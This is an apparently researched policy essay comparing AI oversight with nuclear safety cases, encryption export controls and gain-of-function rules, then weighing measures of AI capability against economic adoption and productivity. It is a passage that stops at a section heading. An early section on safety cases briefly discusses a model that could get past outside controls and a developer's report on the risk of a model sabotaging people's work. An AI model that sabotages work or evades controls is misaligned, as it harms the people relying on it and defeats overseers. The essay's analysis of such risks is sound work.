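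What some developers offer instead is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear regulators have relied on safety cases for decades. The company has to explain why its plant is safe, and the regulator looks for holes in the explanation. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make:

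- The model isn't capable of causing the disaster in question.
- It might be capable, but outside controls would stop it.
- It could get past the controls, but it is trustworthy enough not to try.
- Other AI systems, which people have good reason to trust, judge it to be safe.

The first argument is the easiest to test, but it gets weaker as models improve. Once a developer can no longer make it, they have to rely on controls or on the model's good behaviour, and the evidence for either is much less settled.

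A safety case usually ends in a judgement rather than a failure rate. In a 2025 pilot report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work, Anthropic concluded that the risk of such sabotage contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Readers can check the reasoning, but they can't multiply "very low" by the number of models in use, as they can multiply a reactor's failure rate by the number of reactors. Another weakness is that the developer often decides whether its own case is good enough. Marcus told the Senate that companies should have outside review and a good safety case before they release a model to something like 100 million people. A licensing system could require both even if nobody ever worked out a failure rate.

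### Who pays for an accident

American law also makes the nuclear industry insure itself. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must buy private insurance, now $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute, up to roughly $166 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together come to about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about costs beyond that. After a serious accident, victims generally don't have to prove that anyone was negligent. In return, the law limits what the industry owes. Critics call this limit a subsidy, and they have a point, since compensation after Fukushima has come to several times $16 billion.

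Insurers in 1957 had almost no record of reactor accidents, which is partly why Congress stepped in. So the lack of a failure rate for AI needn't rule out a similar scheme. Harm from AI would be harder to trace, though. Investigators can tell which plant released radiation, but a fraudster or hacker may have used several models, one of which may be an open-weight model that somebody else modified. CNAS (2023), a Washington research organisation, raised this problem with modified models.

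Senator Josh Hawley proposed lawsuits instead of a new agency, because he expected AI companies to capture the agency. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked the witnesses. Lawsuits may work well for ordinary harms, and the threat of being sued gives companies a reason to be careful. But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, which is a good argument for having both inspectors and insurance.

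The shared pool gives every operator a financial reason to care about the worst-run plant in the country. *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Bhardwaj, October 2026) argues that AI companies are likewise "hostages of one another". If one company releases a dangerous model, others may feel compelled to follow, and a disaster would damage them all. Bhardwaj still considers government regulation essential, but thinks companies could act sooner by regulating themselves as the nuclear industry did.

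The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations months after the Three Mile Island accident. Teams that include staff from other companies inspect plants and give them confidential ratings, which insurers take into account. The institute is widely credited with making plants safer, though it didn't do so alone. It had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The company replaced the plant's leadership only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed it in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. A similar institute for AI would probably also need a regulator that could act when a company ignored its peers.

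### Did regulation make nuclear power too expensive?

Many people draw the opposite lesson from nuclear power. They think regulators made plants so slow and expensive to build that societies lost most of the benefits, and that licensing could do the same to AI. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia came into service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost roughly $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels, so building more plants would probably have prevented more.

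Regulation's share of the expense is harder to establish. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, for 349 reactors in seven countries. American reactors completed after Three Mile Island typically cost 2.8 times as much as those completed before it, but costs rose much less in several other countries and fell in South Korea. The study shows that rising costs aren't inevitable, even for a technology that every country regulates strictly, but it doesn't calculate how much of the increase came from regulation. Koomey and colleagues (2017) objected that leaving out interest hides much of the cost of delays, and that nobody had independently checked the South Korean figures.

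*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) examines why American nuclear plants became more expensive to build. More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from soft costs, such as supervising workers, rather than from reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and the study attributes only part of that to safety rules. Workers on recent projects were also far less productive than the industry had expected. Soft costs and regulatory costs overlap, because an extra supervisor may be there to satisfy a safety rule, but the findings make it difficult to blame regulation for the whole increase.

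Most of these costs come from construction and have no direct equivalent for AI companies, but delay does. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. That would be quick for a reactor, but a frontier model that waited 18 months would be several generations out of date. American reactor builders also had to redo finished work when the rules changed during construction, and AI developers could face a similar problem because AI rules would need to change often. A review that lasted weeks and used tests announced in advance would avoid much of this, though it would also find fewer problems.

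The usual reply is that accidents held nuclear power back as much as regulation did, because they destroyed public support. Italians voted against nuclear power after Chernobyl, and Italy closed its remaining plants. Within months of Fukushima, Germany decided to give up its reactors, although the accident had happened in Japan. The American case is less clear, because utilities were already ordering few reactors before Three Mile Island. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected, and borrowing had become expensive.

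The effects of accidents are also difficult to separate from those of regulation, since accidents lead to new rules. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required better plans for evacuating the area around each plant. On Long Island, the local government concluded that no evacuation from the new Shoreham plant could work and refused to take part in one. The owner finished the plant for around $6 billion but never sold any electricity from it.

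## What do encryption and biology teach that nuclear technology does not?

Inspectors can track uranium because a plant that ships 10 kg abroad has 10 kg less, and its records should show that. But a person who sends a file still has it, so nobody can work out how many copies exist by checking what is left. Encryption software and research on dangerous viruses both consist largely of information, and governments have spent decades trying to control them.

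### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks, shops, armies and criminals all need it. Until 1983 the US government kept all encryption products on its Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles. A company needed the State Department's permission to export anything on the list. The government loosened these controls only gradually, because its intelligence agencies relied on intercepting foreign messages, many of them unencrypted. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials wanted to delay the spread of encryption, though they didn't expect to stop it for good. They also wanted to learn in detail what companies were building.

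An encryption key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. From 1992, companies could export mass-market software much more easily if its keys had no more than 40 bits. The report found no analysis to support that limit and described it as probably a political compromise.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found one in eight days by trying more than 830,000 keys a second on a single $83,000 computer. At that speed, longer keys would have taken the same machine far longer:

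| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | about 2,700 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | more than 10²⁵ years |

A 56-bit key has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key. That was too many for one student to search, but an organisation could still do it by building special hardware. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. Extra machines make no practical difference against a 128-bit key.

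The export limit also weakened products inside the United States, where companies could legally sell encryption of any strength. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and supporting two versions of a product was expensive. Netscape still offered two versions of its web browser, a boxed one that could use 128-bit keys and a free one limited to 40 bits because people abroad could download it. Far more Americans used the free version. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 with 40-bit encryption worldwide, and American customers who wanted stronger encryption had to install it themselves.

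### Is code speech?

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. Its source code, the form that programmers read and write, filled fewer than four printed pages. He sued after the State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish the code, or even instructions in English for writing it.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges on the Ninth Circuit appeals court sided with Bernstein. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. Making them get a licence before exporting it was therefore a *prior restraint*, a form of censorship that American courts seldom allow. This scheme was especially hard to defend because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national interest, had no deadline once they referred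 a case to the president, and didn't have to justify a refusal in court. The dissenting judge thought that most people who export encryption code want to encrypt things with it, not discuss it.

The majority stressed that their ruling was narrow, though people sometimes cite the case as proof that all code is speech. The judges said that much software surely isn't expressive, and they gave no opinion on *object code*, the version that a computer runs. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. As the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* recounts, the government then loosened its rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without deciding it. That month, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the constitution protects source code. Model weights are closer to object code, since people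 mostly run them and can't read them to learn an idea. These cases are therefore weaker support for a right to publish weights than they first appear.

### Why the controls ended

The government gave up the limits in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton ordered officials to move most encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. The rule that followed, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (Federal Register, 1996), let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop *key recovery*, which gives the authorities a way to obtain a user's key. The government retreated from that condition in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export products with keys of any length to most customers after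 a technical review, and it issued the final rules in January 2000.

The National Research Council concluded that export controls had slowed the use of encryption around the world, even though people had been copying strong encryption programs for years. Most companies wanted encryption built into software they already used, which was mostly American, rather than an unsupported program from the internet. The controls did not stop copying, which is the usual explanation for their failure. A disk with an encryption program on it looks like any other disk, and one copy taken abroad can produce any number of others. The rules also exempted printed material, so in 1997 supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, took its source code to Europe as books and scanned the pages.

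Foreign suppliers weakened American export controls less than one might expect from their number. One survey had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but many of the foreign ones seem to have been poor. The committee found a British product that accepted a one-character key, and a government study found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. However, the controls could not stop major powers, which were some of the most important targets, from writing their own encryption.

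Commercial demand probably did the most to end the controls. Online shopping needed strong encryption, and the forum post *Restricting dangerous research* points out that American companies risked losing business because they had to sell weaker products abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) reports that the new policy appeared to satisfy industry, while privacy groups still worried about surveillance. That suggests industry's complaints had more influence, although Bernstein's lawsuit also put pressure on the government, and the causes are hard to separate completely. Lack of interest may explain some of the slow uptake abroad, since few Americans used encryption even though no law stopped them.

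### The bird-flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by early 2012 it had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altering the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They argued that the work would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early. Critics feared that an accident, or someone copying the work, could start a pandemic.

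In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave important details out of both papers. The following March the board changed its mind after seeing revised versions, unanimously about Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 about Fouchier's. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's paper as an export and made him get a licence before he sent the final version to *Science*. Both papers were out by June. Withholding the details was difficult partly because officials hadn't found a workable way to give them only to the scientists who needed them. This problem is common with hazardous information, because many people in many countries may have a good reason to have it.

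The dispute brought wide attention to *dual-use research of concern*. Grinbaum and Adomaitis trace the usual definition to the Fink report of 2004. The definition covers research that could reasonably lead to knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misuse to threaten public health, farming, the environment or national security. The word "directly" narrows the definition, since almost any biological research might eventually help an attacker.

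From 2012, American funders checked projects against a list of 15 pathogens and toxins and a list of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. If a project matched both lists, officials weighed its risks against its benefits and could require safeguards. The government stopped funding some experiments on the flu, SARS and MERS viruses in 2014, and allowed funding again in 2017 under a new review process. It issued a broader policy in 2024, but President Trump ordered it replaced in May 2025, just as it was due to take effect.

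The US government's July 2026 policy drops the list of pathogens. Researchers must now consider whether work on any biological agent could seriously harm society through one of seven outcomes, including easier spread and weaker immunity. That harm can include an *information hazard*, meaning harm from the knowledge itself. A project with a substantial risk of such an outcome can't receive federal money. If the outcome is merely possible, an independent board reviews the project, normally within 90 days. Scientists who fail to report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

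A general test covers new dangers that a list would miss, but it is harder to apply because scientists can't be sure what it covers. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks this policy could prove either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert, expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. About half of the 40 projects that officials paused in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Those projects must wait until agencies issue guidance and set up the reviews. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November 2026 as the planned start.

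The policy is much more permissive about computational work. Scientists may still use federal money to write software that designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution that the government considers a concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a White House group will monitor the combination of AI and biology. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make what the software designed. Controlling this step is sensible because laboratories are easier to find than files, but the control only works if the person with the design applies for federal money.

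### Where AI fits

AI shares some features with each of these technologies:

| | Uranium | Encryption software | Pathogen research | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a holder copy it cheaply? | No | Yes | The findings, yes; the virus, only with a suitable laboratory | The weights, yes |
| What is scarce? | Enrichment plants | Very little | Laboratories and skilled staff | Advanced chips for training |
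| What does a new holder still need to cause harm? | A working bomb design | An ordinary computer | A laboratory | Computing power, and for some harms a laboratory |

The National Research Council noticed a similar difference within encryption. Governments could control encryption hardware roughly as they controlled other weapons, but they could not control software in the same way. This suggests that governments have a better chance of controlling the chips used to train AI than the resulting model weights.

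The biggest problem with comparing AI to encryption is that Bernstein could write Snuffle by himself, whereas a frontier model takes a large company and many chips. Governments can therefore regulate a handful of AI developers in a way they never could regulate programmers. They lose this advantage if somebody releases or steals the weights, because the cost of training then no longer limits who can use the model. Foreign competition is also stronger than it was for encryption in 1996, since the best Chinese models are close behind the American ones. American limits on releasing models would probably delay other countries less than the 40-bit limit did.

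Encryption also mostly protects the people who use it. The world managed well enough after the controls ended, but that is weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could download an AI model that could help make a pathogen. Vermeer advises caution about regulating accessible but dangerous AI the way governments regulated encryption, and thinks the rules for genetic engineering may be a better guide.

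Some researchers have tried to borrow directly from biology. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues suggested that AI researchers assess the risks of sensitive work before publishing it, and that developers let people use some systems without handing over copies. Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrite biology's seven categories for language models. For example, an experiment that defeats immunity becomes a model whose output defeats tools for detecting fake content. Some of these translations are rather strained, but looking for specific dangerous abilities before release is a good idea.

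Dangerous knowledge is harder to remove from an AI model than from the bird-flu papers, which the board could read and mark for deletions. A model learns dangerous chemistry along with everything else, and no reviewer can find the relevant weights and delete them. Developers can instead leave hazardous papers out of the training data and test the finished model for dangerous abilities before they release it. These measures work best for dangers somebody has already thought of, and a capable model may still work out some of what its developers left out.

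Biology's reviewers also get most of their power because the government funds the research, whereas companies fund most frontier AI. Even in biology, the July 2026 policy cannot stop privately funded experiments without a new law.

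## How large is the gap between what AI can do and what the economy does with it?

Governments control uranium, encryption and dangerous viruses because they worry about who will get hold of them. Many people in AI companies and in government worry that the people who already have AI do very little with it, which is nearly the opposite concern. OpenAI calls this "capability overhang". Researchers measure four different things, although the term suggests a single quantity, and people often quote one measure as if it were another.

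Besides capability and adoption, they measure depth of use and output. *Depth of use* is how much people use a model once their firm has adopted it. For example, lawyers at a firm with a model that drafts contracts may use it all day or once a week. *Output* is how much legal work the firm gets done, which might not change if the lawyers spend the time they save on checking the model's drafts.

### Capability

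METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, expresses capability as a *time horizon*. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to a model. Models usually do well on tasks that take people minutes and worse on tasks that take days. METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

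where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. The horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works, and it doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with any job of that length. If *b* is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person less than seven hours.

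The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, so it grows about 10 times a year (2^(12/3.6)). OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) still used a doubling time of seven months, or 3.3 times a year.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Part of the problem, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), is that METR, where Cotra works, had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them. Its estimate for one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6,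 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. METR has since added longer tasks.

These horizons are also measured mainly on tasks that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train a model by automatically rewarding right answers. METR's November tests included some tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of those tests useful. Models are improving on tasks like these too, but from a lower starting point.

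Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR-style time horizons are far too long for real work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, they are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that difference may come from his method, since he infers the METR-style figures from a broader index of benchmark scores. But a large difference isn't surprising, because tasks inside a company often depend on things nobody has written down.

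The *Remote Labor Index* is closer to ordinary paid work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects, in fields from architecture to video animation. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours and were worth about $600 on average. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026 the best score was 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

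Better models don't explain all of that rise. In July the testers added a second AI agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. They also gave the leading model a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. A customer could reasonably do both, but the index therefore measures a model together with its tools and budget. The July results also showed that projects that took people longer weren't reliably harder for the AI, which complicates applying METR's horizons outside software.

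Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met an average of 65% of the requirements in October. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Work that meets two-thirds of the requirements may save a colleague a lot of time or none, depending on how hard it is to find and fix the faults.

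### Adoption

Estimates of how many people and firms use AI vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares several American surveys from late 2025. About 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, while about 18% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. At about the same time, 69% of business executives surveyed in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia said their firms used it.

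Some of the differences come from how the questions are worded. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", which an owner might not take to include writing emails or doing the accounts. In late 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function, and the reported share rose from roughly 10% to about 17% almost at once. Most of that rise came from the new wording, so joining the two series would overstate the growth in adoption. The growth before the change is more informative. Allen finds that the share rose by 68% in the year to September 2025, all under the old question. Gowder, summarizing Allen's findings, notes that more than 20% of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026.

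The size of firms matters as well. Suppose that an economy has 90 firms with 5 workers each and 10 firms with 500. If 12 of the small firms and 8 of the large ones use AI, then

- 20 of 100 firms use AI, or 20%, and
- 4,060 of 5,450 workers are at a firm that uses AI, or 74%.

Both figures are correct. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) finds that larger firms are generally more likely to use AI. Because the American economy has many small firms, this could explain much of the difference between the Census figure and the executives' 69%.

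Workers can also use AI without their employer paying for it or knowing about it. So the worker survey may be the better guide to how widely people have taken up AI, and the Census survey to how many businesses have decided to use it. Both surveys show that people are adopting the technology. Three years after ChatGPT brought language models to the general public, 41% of American workers said they used such tools for their jobs.

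### Depth of use

A firm counts as an adopter whether its staff use AI for every task or for one email a fortnight. The four-country survey in *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), also measured how much executives used AI. The research teams put identical questions to nearly 6,000 chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers between November 2025 and January 2026, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week, according to TBPN Digest's *Fed research reveals 80% of firms report no AI productivity impact* (2026). Executives do different work from programmers, and some of their staff probably used AI far more.

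*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives at American firms, likewise describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". Most adopters rent AI from other companies and haven't invested much of their own capital in it.

OpenAI has much more detailed data, because it can see what its customers do. To estimate the overhang, it counts *reasoning tokens*, the fragments of text that a model produces while working through a problem before it answers. Harder questions usually take more. OpenAI compares users who pay for the same $20-a-month Plus plan. The user at the 95th percentile, whom it calls a power user, uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user and almost three times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as many as the typical Plus user.

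OpenAI also finds that, among more than 70 countries with many ChatGPT users, the leading ones use three times as many reasoning tokens per Plus user as the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest averages, ahead of many richer countries. OpenAI acknowledges that the $20 price of Plus is a larger share of income in a poor country, so the people who pay it there may be unusually keen. The ranking may therefore reflect who subscribes more than how well a country uses AI.

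A more basic problem with the sevenfold figure is that it compares users with each other and doesn't measure what the model can do. The ratio would still be seven if every customer doubled their use, and it would fall if the heaviest users stopped using the model, although nobody would be using AI any better. Heavy users of most products use them far more than the median customer does, and people don't usually take that as evidence of an overhang.

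Reasoning tokens also cost money, and using more of them isn't always better. A recipe request doesn't need much reasoning, and a better model might solve the same problem with less. OpenAI calls the measure an "imperfect proxy" that doesn't capture the most AI can do. It thinks the real gap is larger, because the figures leave out people on more expensive plans and software that calls the models directly. The figures also leave out free ChatGPT users.

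OpenAI's figures for business customers are more persuasive. Among active users of paid ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never used a reasoning model and 12% had never used search. These people already had the tools, so neither price nor access can explain why they hadn't tried them. Some may have had no need to, but it seems unlikely that 12% never needed to look anything up.

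OpenAI sells the product it thinks people should use more, and it uses the same report to advertise its services to governments. The numbers may still be right, but OpenAI chose which ones to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the data are private.

### Output

If AI lets people produce more in the same time, it should eventually raise *labour productivity* (output per hour worked). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that the effects on American productivity appear small so far. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but the economists think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, so it does not cover the strongest models of that autumn.

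The executives in the four-country survey gave a similar account. More than two-thirds of their firms used AI, but about 80% reported no effect on productivity. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years.

A rough calculation shows why the effect could be small even if AI works well. The gain in productivity is approximately

(share of workers who use AI) × (share of their hours spent using it) × (share of that time saved).

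Take the 41% of workers from the American survey, borrow the executives' 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week, and assume that AI saves 30% of the time people spend using it. That gives

0.41 × 0.0375 × 0.3 ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%.

Spread over three years, this is less than 0.2% a year, too small to detect in the national figures. The 30% is a guess, and the result would be several times larger if workers used AI for a whole day each week. But AI can be widely adopted and still have a tiny effect on output if workers use it only lightly.

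American productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is how much it would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year, and the actual rise over the three months was about 1.2%. Quarterly figures vary a lot, and statisticians revise them. Their first estimate for this quarter, in November, was 3.6%, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports. The change over a full year is a better guide. It was 2.4%, a decent rate, but one the United States has reached in many years without AI.

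The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres, grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.17% for the whole economy. Output per worker usually grows faster in this sector than in the rest of the economy, but its growth has averaged only 7.68% a year since 2010. The sector produces about 5 or 6% of American GDP, so an extra six points of productivity growth there would add roughly 0.3 points to national productivity growth.

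This may be an early effect of AI, as the St. Louis Fed suggests, but it is hard to tell whether the sector is using AI well or selling it. The sector includes companies that rent out computing power for AI, and their sales have risen sharply. Soto and colleagues look at a wider group of industries highly exposed to AI, including finance and professional services. Productivity has grown faster in those industries than elsewhere, but it also did before generative AI, and the difference hasn't clearly widened.

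Economists interpret the national productivity figures differently. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas originally thought that the gains in individual workplaces did not yet appear in these figures. Since a large upward revision in March 2026, he has seen signs of AI in the data. The Federal Reserve economists' more cautious reading seems better supported, because productivity was already improving before most firms had adopted AI.

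The statistics may also miss some of the gains. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, point out that national accounts treat servers a firm buys as an investment, but the same computing power rented over the internet as a service. Most firms rent their AI, so the accounts don't show how much AI capital each industry uses. Price indexes may also miss improvements in quality. If a company doubles the usefulness of a $20 subscription and still charges $20, statisticians may record no increase in output.

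AI has had a more visible effect on the economy through companies' spending to build it. Soto and colleagues estimate that spending on software, data centres and computers added meaningfully to American GDP growth from 2025 to early 2026, although equipment imports offset much of the gain in some quarters. This spending shows that investors expect people to use AI heavily, but it isn't evidence that people already do.

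### What AI companies earn

Sales are stronger evidence of use, because customers seldom keep paying for something they ignore. Carollo and colleagues report that companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost triple that of a year earlier. By the end of November, its sales were running at about $50 billion a year, though Fortune reported that they had barely grown in two months.

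Even these figures depend on how revenue is defined. In September many outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. Axios later explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that this figure counted sales through partners in full.

Few companies have ever grown this quickly, so it is hard to argue that businesses and consumers are rejecting AI. But $50 billion is less than 0.2% of American GDP, and some of OpenAI's customers are abroad. A company can triple its sales every year for some time before it noticeably affects a $30 trillion economy.

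### Can anyone measure the gap itself?

It is tempting to compare how quickly each of these things is growing:

| Measure | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | about 10 times | one year, at the latest trend |
| Best score on the Remote Labor Index | 16.5 times | October 2025 to November 2026 |
| OpenAI's revenue | almost 3 times | year to the third quarter of 2026 |
| Share of US firms using AI | 1.7 times | year to September 2025 |
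| US output per hour | 1.02 times | year to the third quarter of 2026 |

Capability seems to be far ahead, but the table can't show by how much. A time horizon of 27 hours and an 18% share of firms are in different units, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Their growth rates aren't comparable either, because a time horizon can grow tenfold every year without limit, whereas a share that starts at 18% can't grow even sixfold before it reaches 100%. Growth also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose 16.5-fold, but the share of projects that the AI failed fell by only two-fifths, from 97.5% to 58.7%. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as a thermometer does, so a tenfold longer horizon needn't mean a tenfold more useful model.

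A real measure of the gap would need the same units on both sides. One could list the tasks in an economy, weight each by its value, and work out

gap = (share of work that AI could do well enough and more cheaply) − (share of work that people actually give it).

The Remote Labor Index begins to measure what AI can do in one kind of freelance work, but nobody seems to have counted how much of that work clients now give to AI. It would also be hard to show that AI does the work "more cheaply". Soto and colleagues stress that a time horizon measures technical feasibility and leaves out the cost of fitting a model into a firm's own systems. Some people also use AI for work it does badly, and counting that use would make the gap look smaller even though it leaves people worse off.

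The evidence supports a modest version of the claim. AI's ability to do tasks with checkable answers has improved much faster than national productivity, and many people who have AI tools use them lightly. The claim that people are slow to try AI is much weaker, given how many workers already use it and how fast sales have grown. OpenAI goes further and says that most countries are "operating far short" of what today's systems make possible. That may well be true in software, where the models are strongest. But when a system still fails on nearly six in ten projects, a client who doesn't use it for them isn't necessarily missing out.

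## Why might the economy absorb AI more slowly than AI improves?

A hospital may leave an AI system unused because the system isn't good enough, or because the hospital hasn't yet worked out how to fit a capable system into its daily work. The first problem is *missing ability* and the second is *friction*. Forecasts of AI's effects depend on which is more common, because better models fix missing ability but may do little about friction. Economists have mostly studied friction, and their favourite example is the electric motor.

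### How factories took up electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. By 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't reach half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity then grew by about 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, far faster than in the decade before. The economic historian Paul David set out these dates in 1990 to explain why computers hadn't yet raised productivity. Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarises David's suggestion that such delays are normal as a general-purpose technology spreads.

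In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft below the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft down to the machines. Owners arranged the machines around the shaft, even if the work had to travel back and forth across the building. The Great Reskill describes how owners who bought electric motors around 1900 used them to turn the same shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left everything else as it was.

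The larger gains came when factories put a small motor on each machine. Owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, move into lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Engineers were recommending this around 1900, but factories were slow to change. The old buildings still worked, so it seldom paid to replace them, and electricity remained expensive until large utilities could supply it. Architects and managers also had to learn how to design the new kind of factory.

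An office that uses AI to write the same weekly report for the same meeting is at roughly the same stage as a factory that used an electric motor to turn its old drive shaft. Bontadini and colleagues cite an older argument from the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts that a manufacturer adopting new machinery must also change its jobs, suppliers and incentives at the same time, and that changing only one of them may make things worse.

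Electrification shows that reorganisation can take a generation, but doesn't prove that it must. AI doesn't need a new building, and a firm with an internet connection can start using it the same day. Some of the forty years also went on making electricity cheaper and motors better, so friction doesn't explain the whole delay.

### Investment that statisticians don't see

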